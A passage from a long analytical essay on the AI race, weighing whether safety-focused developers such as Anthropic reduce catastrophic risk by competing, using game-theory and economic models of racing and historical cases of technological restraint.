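None of this shows whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals, which may have had worse lapses and not disclosed them. But the company's staff seem confident that it is. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit in September 2026, said his Anthropic colleagues were "locked in a race to get there first" on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly. When Anthropic's in-house institute warned in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that a slowdown might let the least cautious developers catch up, a critic asked which less cautious developers it meant. The question is reasonable, because the premise needs a comparison with named rivals.

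### A narrow win

The example also treats *p* as fixed for each developer, but it must depend on how far ahead the developer is when it wins. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises to hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

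So Anthropic expects to be most careful when it is well ahead. Suppose it has such a lead in half of its wins, and in the other half a rival is too close for Anthropic to delay, so it is no safer than anyone else. Joining then lowers the risk by about 1.9 points instead of 3.75. A developer that intensifies the race may also shorten the lead it hopes to use for safety work.

*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* (Karnofsky, 2023) says that a several-month lead could allow huge amounts of automated safety research. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) considers when a leading company should pause, and suggests accepting some risk of losing control early on to save time for making the handover of work to AIs safe. Both plans need a leader that will slow down. The playbook warns that it is hard to tell reliably whether a lab's leadership will do this, because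 until AI is actually dangerous enough to kill everyone, a lab can nearly always argue that it must move fast now to stay relevant and do good later. Karnofsky disclosed at the time that his wife was Anthropic's president and co-founder, and he has since joined the company.

### Helping without winning

A developer can also make its rivals safer while losing to them, as Amodei hopes to do with his "race to the top." In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky stresses that other companies are more likely to adopt cheap safety measures, and that a frontier company can tell the world what its models are doing. Having one of the best models makes all of this easier, but the developer doesn't have to be first.

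Most of this enters the formula as a reduction in *q*. If the careful developer's presence lowers the risk when a rival wins by *c* points, joining gains *f* × (*q* − *p*) + (1 − *f*) × *c*, before subtracting any harm from joining. If *c* is 2 points, the gain in the original example rises from 3.75 to 5.25. The best argument for being at the frontier rather than first is that a developer can reduce the risk without winning. In the same example, a developer that has no chance of winning but makes its rivals 5 points safer does more good than one that wins a quarter of the time and doesn't make its rivals any safer.

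It is hard to say how large *c* has been. Karnofsky points to training methods that have spread throughout the industry, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour. But he concedes that some people see these methods as commercial innovations that make AI more useful. If they are right, the methods also belong in *a*, since a more useful product brings in money for the next model. Filters against jailbreaks are a clearer case, because their main purpose is safety and Anthropic has worked to make them cheap enough to copy.

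Carlsmith is wary of any story in which Anthropic does good at a crippling cost to its business. That seems sensible, and it limits *c* to what Anthropic can achieve with measures that cost it fairly little. Carlsmith adds that a comparison with a world without Anthropic should include what its staff would be doing instead. Some of them would presumably be doing safety research elsewhere, so *c* should count only what they add by being at a frontier company.

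Influence on regulation affects the overall risk through *s*. If governments listen to Anthropic because it builds leading models, its presence might make a binding agreement more likely, which would make *s* negative. An *s* of −4 percent would add another point to the case for joining. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, suggests one way Anthropic could influence regulation. The company's risk reports assess the overall danger as well as its own contribution, so it can use them to signal that the industry's risk has become unacceptable.

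A frontier company can also use its influence to resist rules. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why Anthropic consistently opposes regulation that would slow everyone down. Amodei calls for legal speed limits in his November 2026 essay, which partly answers that complaint. How much Anthropic has changed the odds of a halt still depends on what governments do and what they would have done without the company.

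### Which numbers anyone has

Developers have tried to assess only one of these quantities in any detail, the risk from their own models, and they mostly describe it in words rather than numbers. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept the risk from automated research at "low" but with less confidence, according to the security blogger, because its best tests had become too easy for the models. METR (2026) had found that the evidence didn't adequately support the previous report's claim that this risk was very low. METR's reviewers had access to non-public material, so outsiders probably can't assess the risk much better.

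The formula also needs three quantities that nobody has measured: the risk from rivals' models, the effect of joining on the speed of the race, and the effect of abstaining on the chance of a halt. Karnofsky thinks that if everyone who shares his views avoided AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the result would be worse overall. That would make *a* small but not zero. This is an informed guess by someone who acknowledges a large financial stake in the answer.

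Anthropic has at least accepted that this is the right kind of comparison. Its policy provides for a "marginal risk analysis", in which the company argues that the risks from its own systems look lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), likes that the company reports this figure alongside the absolute one. But "unavoidably" treats the rivals' risk as fixed, as the trolley picture does, and a company that speeds up its rivals has helped to create some of that risk. If Anthropic relies on such an analysis while the industry's risk is high, its policy requires it to compare itself with competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public. The policy doesn't require an estimate of how much Anthropic's own progress drives its competitors, although that could decide whether its participation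 lowers the overall risk.

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith made this comparison without numbers by imagining the AI landscape with and without the company. He felt worse about the version without it and concluded that Anthropic was probably doing more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He also thought that at some point it might be right for Anthropic to drop out of the race and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it shares freely, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

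## Do companies have to race even when racing is dangerous?

Carlsmith compared the AI industry with and without Anthropic, but the other companies wouldn't behave the same way in both cases. Each company's choices also depend on what it expects the others to do. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, can be used to check whether these expectations leave AI companies no choice but to race.

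### One table, three games

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each either pace (slow down enough for safety work to keep up) or race. The numbers below are invented scores for how good each outcome is for each company, with the chance of catastrophe included. A's score comes first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 90, 90 | 50, 95 |
| **A races** | 95, 50 | 60, 60 |

If B paces, A gets 90 by pacing and 95 by racing. If B races, A gets 50 by pacing and 60 by racing. So A should race whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both end up with 60 when they could have had 90. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Promises don't help much, because a company gains five points by breaking its promise while the other keeps its own, so something has to enforce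 the deal or change the payoffs.

The lone racer's score might be 80 rather than 95, perhaps because a company racing alone could still lose control of what it builds. If B races, A should still race. But if B paces, A now prefers to pace too, by 90 to 80. This is a stag hunt, named for hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. The outcome is stable if both companies pace or if both race, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. Nobody has to force a company to keep a deal to pace, but the company must be confident enough that its rival will keep it too.

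Finally, if the score when both race falls from 60 to 40, A does better by pacing even when B races, scoring 50 instead of 40, because the added danger from a second racer outweighs the value of a chance of winning. Pacing is then best whatever the other company does, and game theorists call this game harmony.

Public statements by company heads don't settle whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this to suggest that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. That would fit a stag hunt, but players in a prisoner's dilemma would give the same answers, because in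 both games everyone prefers a joint slowdown to a race. The games differ in whether Hassabis or Amodei would be tempted to race ahead once the others had stopped. Amodei probably thinks someone would be, since he added that an "enforceable agreement" is very hard to get.

### Racing without a race

In her 2023 article for TIME, Katja Grace argued that AI is not clearly an arms race. In a classic arms race, both sides spend heavily on weapons and neither gains, but a side that stops loses. With AI, rushing could be the losing move. She says this depends on how much safer a slower pace would be, how far one developer's safety work protects everyone, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. It also depends on how much the danger grows when another developer speeds up, and on how the others respond.

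Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that companies can be racing even when it is not in their interest. She compares this to champions aggressively playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also imagines rival cities hurrying to haul wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing this is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse.

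Grace cares about the distinction because companies use the race to justify imposing large risks on other people and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. Both justifications depend on racing being in a company's interest.

How dangerous does AI have to be before it stops paying? A philosophy teacher works this out in a forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Suppose a company could race while its rival paces. With probability *q* its AI destroys everyone, at a cost *D*, and otherwise the company wins a prize *W*. If nobody builds, nothing changes. Racing alone then beats pausing together only when (1 − *q*) × *W* is larger than *q* × *D*, so the tipping point is

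*q* = *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The companies face a prisoner's dilemma if the risk of doom is below a tipping point, and a stag hunt if it is above. The tipping point is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei estimates the risk at 10 to 25 percent, which would put him in a stag hunt if he thinks doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

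The formula leaves out how bad it is to lose to a rival, because a company can't lose to a rival that has paused. But this does affect how much a company needs to trust its rival to pause. Suppose the risk of doom is 20 percent, winning scores 1 and doom scores −9. If losing to a rival scores −1, a company should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause. If losing scores −5, that threshold rises to 71 percent. So fear of losing can keep companies racing even when they would all prefer that everyone stop.

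One commenter objected that the prize might be enormous for an individual. Someone who expects advanced AI to end aging could see a choice between dying and living more or less forever. The post's author conceded that heads of AI companies might think this way. If they do, they could be in a real prisoner's dilemma, while most people, who have less to gain from one company beating another, would be better off if all the companies slowed down. Grace made a similar point in 2023 about researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune.

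One weakness of her Trojan horse comparison is that a company that declines to build AI is still at risk from a rival's AI, whereas a city that leaves the horse outside its gates is safe from the soldiers. Economists have built several models of this situation.

### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earlier models, in which *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. To each team, its own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad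 as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than watching a rival win. But one time in *n* it would have won anyway, and then the trimming only adds risk. Teams stop trimming when the gain and the loss balance, which happens at

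*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so disaster is as likely as not. Five teams choose 0.2. Halving the enmity between two teams brings them to full safety.

In this model, an extra competitor makes every team less careful, which is the worry behind premise 4. A team also takes more risks to win if it believes a rival's victory would be terrible. OpenAI's founders held that belief when they feared that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship.

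The chance of disaster also rises, from 50 to 67 percent, if the two teams learn their own skill level or each other's. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

A disaster in this model scores 0, so no team's expected payoff can fall below 0. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, drop that limit. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and the more firms there are, the larger the share that goes to speed. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but in larger markets they expect a loss and race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe reaches a firm whether or not it is in the market, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that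 wins."

Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. With two firms and a 20 percent risk, each expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. With five firms and a 40 percent risk, each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 100 = −28. If one of the five could lower the risk only to 38 percent by quitting, it would expect −38, which is worse than −28, so it stays. Quitting would be better only if it brought the risk below 28 percent. The firm's decision depends on how much its own departure would reduce the danger, and a firm that underestimates this may race when it shouldn't.

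Two of the model's other results fit the inevitability argument less well. Firms can gain from a credible commitment to go slower, because competitors should respond by slowing down too, which contradicts premise 5. A government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed could also make private rivals more cautious. This resembles the case for a responsible developer joining the race, except that the project does good by not trying to come first.

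### The suicide region

The strongest claim that companies must race comes from the finance scholar David Tan. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players who could each deploy AGI. It costs *I* to deploy and is worth *V* if it works. The probability that it is safe is *π*, which rises with time spent on safety research. If it isn't safe, both players suffer a ruin of size *D*. The player that deploys second gets a share *S* of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are

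Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player therefore prefers to lead once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large the ruin *D* is. Deploying is worthwhile in itself only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*), which grows with *D*. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region".

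Suppose *π* is 80 percent, *I* is 10, *D* is 400 and the follower gets nothing. A player prefers to lead once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying it has a positive expected payoff only above 112.5. If AGI is worth 100, the expected payoff is −10 for leading and −80 for following, so both players race towards an outcome they expect to be bad. Doubling *D* lowers the payoffs to −90 and −160, but leading is still better by 70.

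Tan also models the better-hands premise. A player that thinks it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to go first, the "saviour premium", equal to *D* times the difference between the two safety probabilities. If it rates itself at 80 percent and its rival at 60, the premium is 80 points, enough to make it deploy even if AGI would earn it nothing. The premium grows with *D*, so the players most afraid of catastrophe have the most reason to hurry. If both players believe they are the safer one, each rushes to deploy first to prevent the other from causing a catastrophe.

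In Tan's model, a "Chernobyl moment", a limited disaster that people sometimes hope would frighten everyone into cooperating, does little by itself. It may convince both players that *D* is larger than they thought, but *D* doesn't affect who wants to go first, and with a saviour premium a larger *D* speeds them up. An accident might also teach them that *π* is lower, which does raise the threshold, but in the example halving *π* raises it only from 12.5 to 25. Such warning shots help if they lead governments to change the payoffs. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits this reasonably well, since Amodei responded to it by asking for shared limits.

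One way to change the payoffs is to impose liability only on the player who deploys. Nobody would be left to collect after an extinction, so Tan wants developers to post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to reach 2*D*, twice one player's loss from ruin, to close the suicide region completely, and Tan acknowledges that no company or state could pay that. A smaller deposit would still help. In the example, a deposit of 100 would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5. The other way is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause" that passes some of the winner's profits to others. In the example, the follower would need about 47 percent of the prize.

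The argument depends heavily on the follower's line, which assumes that if one player waits, its rival deploys immediately at the same risk, so waiting achieves nothing. If both instead waited until *π* reached 95 percent, the leader would get 65 and the follower −20. A player with an even chance of being either would then expect 22.5, much better than −10. Tan openly treats the opponent's acceleration as the default rather than a choice, on the grounds that the race is already under way. But this assumes the inevitability premise and premise 5, so the model can't be evidence for either.

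### When rivals can see and respond

In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, rivals do respond. Two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, and each can watch the other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than a firm can race. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. Starting level with safety, the pair do at least as well by pacing as by racing once the effective risk of disaster reaches

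(1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*)

which is the extra profit growth they get from racing together. If racing would add 10 percent a year, a disaster risk above 10 percent a year makes it a bad deal for both.

Their results match the three games in the table. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies where neither firm gains by switching alone. At middling risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At high risk, only pacing is. So danger restrains these firms, whereas it cancels out for Tan's players.

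The earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh shows why a rival's response matters. Suppose development has reached the point where going further adds more risk than profit, even for a firm whose rival stands still. If A stops, B alone is creating all the additional danger, so B's best move is to stop too. A can predict this, so A can safely stop first. This works only if each firm notices quickly when the other stops and trusts that the other is rational. If news travels too slowly, or if each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be the sort that never stops, both may race until disaster strikes. At middling levels of trust, better monitoring can do harm at first, because each firm would rather wait for confirmation that the other has stopped.

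Secrecy also makes pacing harder, because a firm that hides its newest models for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could therefore help with pacing as well as safety checks, if they could assure competitors that a company had really slowed down. More information made things worse in the 2013 model, but the teams in that model learned about each other's skill and chose their safety level only once. With evaluators, companies would learn about each other's conduct and could respond to it.

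Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about restraint by a single company. In Gan's model, each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power to use for capability research. An industry moving together would accept another month of delay only if it lowered the danger by at least 0.25 percent, the monthly rate at which the labs discount future income. One of three racing labs would require 8.3 percent. About 7.5 percentage points of the difference arise because the lab could lose the prize, and 0.5 because it counts only a third of the danger it creates. The racing labs go from automated coding to AI that outdoes top experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent.

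If one lab adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the world gets much less of the benefit. But a little restraint by one lab makes the others slow down only when the prize is very large compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway, and when the prize is smaller, they speed up. Economists' models therefore give conflicting results on premise 5, and the safest reading is that restraint by one lab usually achieves something, though less than an agreement would.

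Safety rules that don't limit speed also achieve less than one might expect. Gan considers a case in which every lab raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent. The labs respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 percent. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that provides for safety audits but no speed limit. Gan expects that it won't slow the race.

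These figures illustrate a scenario and don't estimate the real risk. Gan takes the 75 percent from another group's worked example and sets the strength of the competition so that the labs choose the speed assumed for them. This assumes that racing is the labs' best strategy. The same method could make the behaviour of Grace's chess players look sensible, by assuming a large enough prize.

### What makes cooperation possible

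Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, approached the problem from the other end in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They asked what would make a company willing to cooperate. If *p* is the probability that its rival will pace, a company should pace when

*p* × (both pace) + (1 − *p*) × (lone pacer) > *p* × (lone racer) + (1 − *p*) × (both race)

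With the stag hunt scores, *p* has to be above 50 percent for cooperation to be the better choice. The paper's five conditions for cooperation either raise *p* or lower the level it has to reach.

| Condition | Example in the stag hunt | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company becomes surer of its rival | 50% |
| Shared upside | Both pace: 90 becomes 100 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Lone pacer: 50 becomes 55 | 33% |
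| Low advantage | Lone racer: 80 becomes 70 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Both race: 60 becomes 55 | 33% |

Tan's liability proposal reduces what a company gains by racing while others hold back (low advantage). The windfall clause mostly reduces what a company loses by holding back while others race (low exposure). In the prisoner's dilemma no amount of trust is enough, so the payoffs have to change first. Repeated dealings can partly change them, because a company that cheats now has to expect retaliation later. But if one sudden advance could decide the race, the other companies may never get a chance to retaliate.

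Askell and her colleagues also argue that competition doesn't ruin safety in industries like pharmaceuticals because regulation, liability and customers have made safety failures expensive for companies. Industries can do part of this on their own. American nuclear operators run an institute that inspects their plants, and it has a better reputation than the chemical industry's equivalent, possibly because a government regulator backs it with real penalties.

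### Explaining the race and justifying it

All these models are simplified. Askell and her colleagues point out that real cooperation comes in degrees, that a company can neglect safety without meaning to, and that rivals may not be able to tell whether someone has broken a deal. Most of the models also assume identical firms, so they can't be used to test whether one developer is safer than another. Tan's saviour premium requires only a belief that one is. The models also largely leave out the public and the people inside a company, whose personal interests, such as fame and wealth, and whose fears may not match the company's interests. Even Tan's benevolent planner counts the harm of ruin only to the two players, not to everybody else on Earth. Races between governments raise further problems, especially over verification.

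The models explain how sensible people can join a race they expect to end badly. A company that is sure its rivals won't slow down will often do best by racing, which then confirms its rivals' belief that it won't slow down either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the usual prisoner's dilemma picture partly for this reason, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In a stag hunt, "they will build it anyway" can be true merely because everyone acts on that belief.

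This is a much weaker conclusion than the inevitability argument needs. In an equilibrium, no company can do better by changing course alone. That doesn't show that a company was right to enter, and these models give some reason to think it wasn't. Gan estimates a 53 percent chance of catastrophe with two labs and 75 percent with three, even though the third lab is no more reckless than the others and adds no danger at a given speed. A careful newcomer would have to be safe enough, or influential enough, to offset those 22 points, which is more than the 15 points that separated the careful developer from its rival in the earlier example. The comparison also assumes that the first two labs would have kept going at their own pace without the third. A payoff table can't show whether that is true of the actual industry, because it depends on money, chips and people.

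## Would advanced AI be built without the developers who call themselves responsible?

Hardly anyone disputes that somebody would eventually build advanced AI if today's careful developers all quit. The inevitability argument depends on the stronger claim that somebody would build it just as soon.

Even a short delay can matter. In the earlier worked example, a careful developer lowered the risk by 3.75 percentage points by joining the race. Suppose each extra year of preparation would lower the risk by 5 points. Joining then does more harm than good if it brings advanced AI forward by more than nine months. If an extra year would lower the risk by only 2 points, joining does more harm than good if it brings advanced AI forward by more than nearly two years. Amodei thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so on his view the premise holds only if a developer's absence would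 delay advanced AI by months rather than years.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people habitually treat any force that isn't zero as if it were unlimited, and so see no value in stalling AI unless it can be stalled forever. She admits that this may be unfair. But "they'll only build it a few years later" is a common reply to proposals for slowing down, even though those proposals are meant to gain a few years.

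### Rivals a few months behind

The best evidence that advanced AI would be built just as soon without these developers is how closely others follow the leaders. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the easiest to compare. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days they took to match the scores of closed models. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task the models can complete. It estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the gap should shrink. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the research group Epoch AI also finds an average gap of about four months.

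If a leading company closed, its customers could also switch to another developer's models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. If Anthropic shut down, much of that money would presumably help fund its competitors' next models. Investors are also willing to fund other developers. Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in a single funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

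Rivals know the basic method because OpenAI's researchers published it in 2020, but the details are harder to get. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data, so a company can download a finished model without learning how to make the next one.

All these figures measure how fast a follower can repeat what a leader has already done, not how fast it would go without a leader. In an online forum debate about Anthropic, one participant gave the example of o1, the OpenAI model that popularised training AI to reason at length before answering. Many labs had been experimenting with the idea, but they put serious resources into it only after OpenAI had shown that it worked. Nobody knows how long the others would have taken on their own, but it would probably have been longer than four months.

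Suppose the leaders are three years from advanced AI and the followers are four months behind them. If the leaders all quit and the followers keep their speed, advanced AI arrives four months late. But if the followers, with no one to copy, go only two-thirds as fast, they need five years, so it arrives two years late. The delay depends much more on how much of the followers' speed comes from the leaders than on the size of the gap today.

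### Who would have to leave

Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a September 2026 newsletter article, that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them. He points to revenues, benchmark scores and AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. This seems to count against the claim that advanced AI will be built anyway, because if two companies do most of the work, progress should slow considerably without them.

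If both companies left, AI development would be set back substantially. If only one left, the other would carry on, and the delay would be at most the time between them, plus whatever the remaining company lost without its rival's ideas and competition. Each company can therefore be right that its own withdrawal would change little, but wrong to assume the same of a joint withdrawal.

The participant who raised o1 guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, advanced AI would arrive five to ten years later, because everyone else was either copying them or pursuing approaches that wouldn't work. That guess predates the strong open models of 2026, and the delay now looks much too long. It still seems right, though, that persuading one company to stop might be a valuable step towards persuading all three, even if it caused little delay by itself.

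The same debate also covered whether individual researchers matter. One machine-learning expert had decided about ten years earlier not to work on making AI more capable, and couldn't tell whether this had achieved anything. The expert had come up with several good ideas years before others did, but might have carried them out badly. Perhaps just asking good questions over lunch at OpenAI would have sped the company up by 2 percent. Hundreds of people might have made the same choice, and AI companies would have wanted to hire about ten of them.

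Another participant replied that breakthroughs often come from a few people whose approach was unpopular until it succeeded. They gave the example of Alec Radford, who developed OpenAI's first GPT model, and didn't think someone else would have had the idea a month later if he had dropped it.

Both could easily be right. Suppose one researcher in a hundred, like Radford, would set the field back a year by abstaining, and the other 99 would make no difference. Then a researcher who abstains delays AI by less than four days on average, and nobody can tell in advance which researchers would matter. When a whole company stops, the field loses hundreds of researchers at once, unless they go to work for its competitors.

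Chips are a tighter bottleneck than people. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips that AI developers use, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Amodei himself expects export controls on chips to hold autocracies back by a few years. If withholding chips can delay advanced AI by years in some countries, the date it arrives isn't fixed, and governments that control the supply have much more influence over it than any one company does.

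### Companies founded to beat someone

The inevitability argument may also have helped create the rivals that its proponents point to. DeepMind's founders worried early on about dangerous AI. They took money from investors including Jaan Tallinn, who shared the worry, and Google later bought the company. Altman and Musk started OpenAI so that Google wouldn't build advanced AI first. Dario Amodei and several colleagues came to distrust Altman, left OpenAI, and founded Anthropic. Tallinn invested in its first funding round. Musk had also fallen out with OpenAI, and started his own AI company in 2023, as Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* recounts. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, later left to start Safe Superintelligence.

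Most of these founders thought they could do better than the people already in front, and each new company gave the others one more competitor to worry about. But the new companies may only have divided the same money and talent more ways, without bringing advanced AI any closer. To show that the argument sped up AI development, critics need evidence that the field would otherwise have moved more slowly.

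The most detailed attempt is a long forum post, a self-described one-sided case against Anthropic that relies heavily on the journalist Karen Hao's reporting on OpenAI. Around 2019, a model trained on a few dozen chips counted as large. Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand at once. Many colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but he argued that OpenAI should build the biggest model as fast as possible, then hold it back and use the lead to make it safe. In January 2020 he and three others who would later help found Anthropic published the scaling laws, from which every other lab could estimate what it would gain from more chips and data. By June OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, sooner than Amodei had intended.

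Other companies noticed, and DeepMind moved more resources into large language models. Geoffrey Irving, who has since proposed the trial pause described earlier, had already circulated a memo there arguing for scaling, which he had brought from OpenAI.

The other companies' inaction is more revealing. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models. Its research chief, Jeff Dean, proposed pooling the company's computing power for one giant model, but executives held off until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. Meta's leaders turned down similar requests. In China, big technology companies treated GPT-3 as just another project, and a Chinese researcher told Hao that no team there could have raised a billion dollars without explaining what the technology was for. Hao concluded that nobody in Silicon Valley outside OpenAI would have spent on that scale either. The post's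 author guesses that OpenAI sped up the arrival of a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years.

Google's hesitation is strong evidence against the claim that, in 2019, others would have built advanced AI just as soon. Google had the money, staff and key invention, but waited more than two years after GPT-3. The evidence that Anthropic's founders in particular affected the timing is weaker. Sutskever, Radford and Altman also pushed for scaling, and chips were getting cheaper every year, so somebody would probably have tried scaling before long.

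The people involved have offered several defences, including the premise that AI would be built anyway. Another is that safety research needed better models. In 2019 Amodei told Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values, because he was trying to train AI on people's feedback. A third is the worry about "hardware overhang", in which developers wait while chips improve, then someone uses all the spare computing power at once and AI advances too suddenly for anyone to adapt. Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI and later became an Anthropic trustee, thinks this danger was real. He guesses that avoiding it did more good than all the extra safety research a slower field would have produced.

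The critics reply that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more, so the overhang never goes away. A more basic problem is that the overhang defence contradicts the inevitability premise. If another company would have scaled up just as soon, there would have been no spare hardware to worry about. Christiano may have a good defence of the decision to speed AI up, but in making it he concedes the critics' main claim.

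Amodei gave a more general answer in September 2026. He argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states. He also thought rushing would be reckless, so Anthropic has tried to find a middle way. His argument gives a reason to build AI, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3 needed ten thousand chips in 2020.

The premise that advanced AI will be built anyway is much truer now than when OpenAI and Anthropic were founded, partly because people acted on it. A developer deciding in 2026 whether to quit has rivals with tens of billions of dollars and models only months behind its own. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic faced much less competition, so they can't use today's race to show that they were right to expect it.

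### Technologies that people held back

In her 2022 essay, Grace also uses history to argue against the premise. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or left alone out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. For example, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Valuable technologies can also be delayed because nobody works hard on them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illnesses were killing around 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

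Her examples show that people don't always build whatever is possible and profitable. But she was collecting cases of restraint, and restraint has also failed many times. Some of the restraint she found was also limited to certain places. France bans fracking, for instance, while the United States used it to become the world's largest oil producer. Whether her examples are relevant to AI depends on why restraint worked in each case.

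Biologists' pause on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, comes closest to what some AI developers now propose. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Scientists complied, and in February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier work and barred a few experiments. In 1976 the US government turned these rules into guidelines for the research it funded, and it later relaxed them as the dangers turned out to be smaller than feared.

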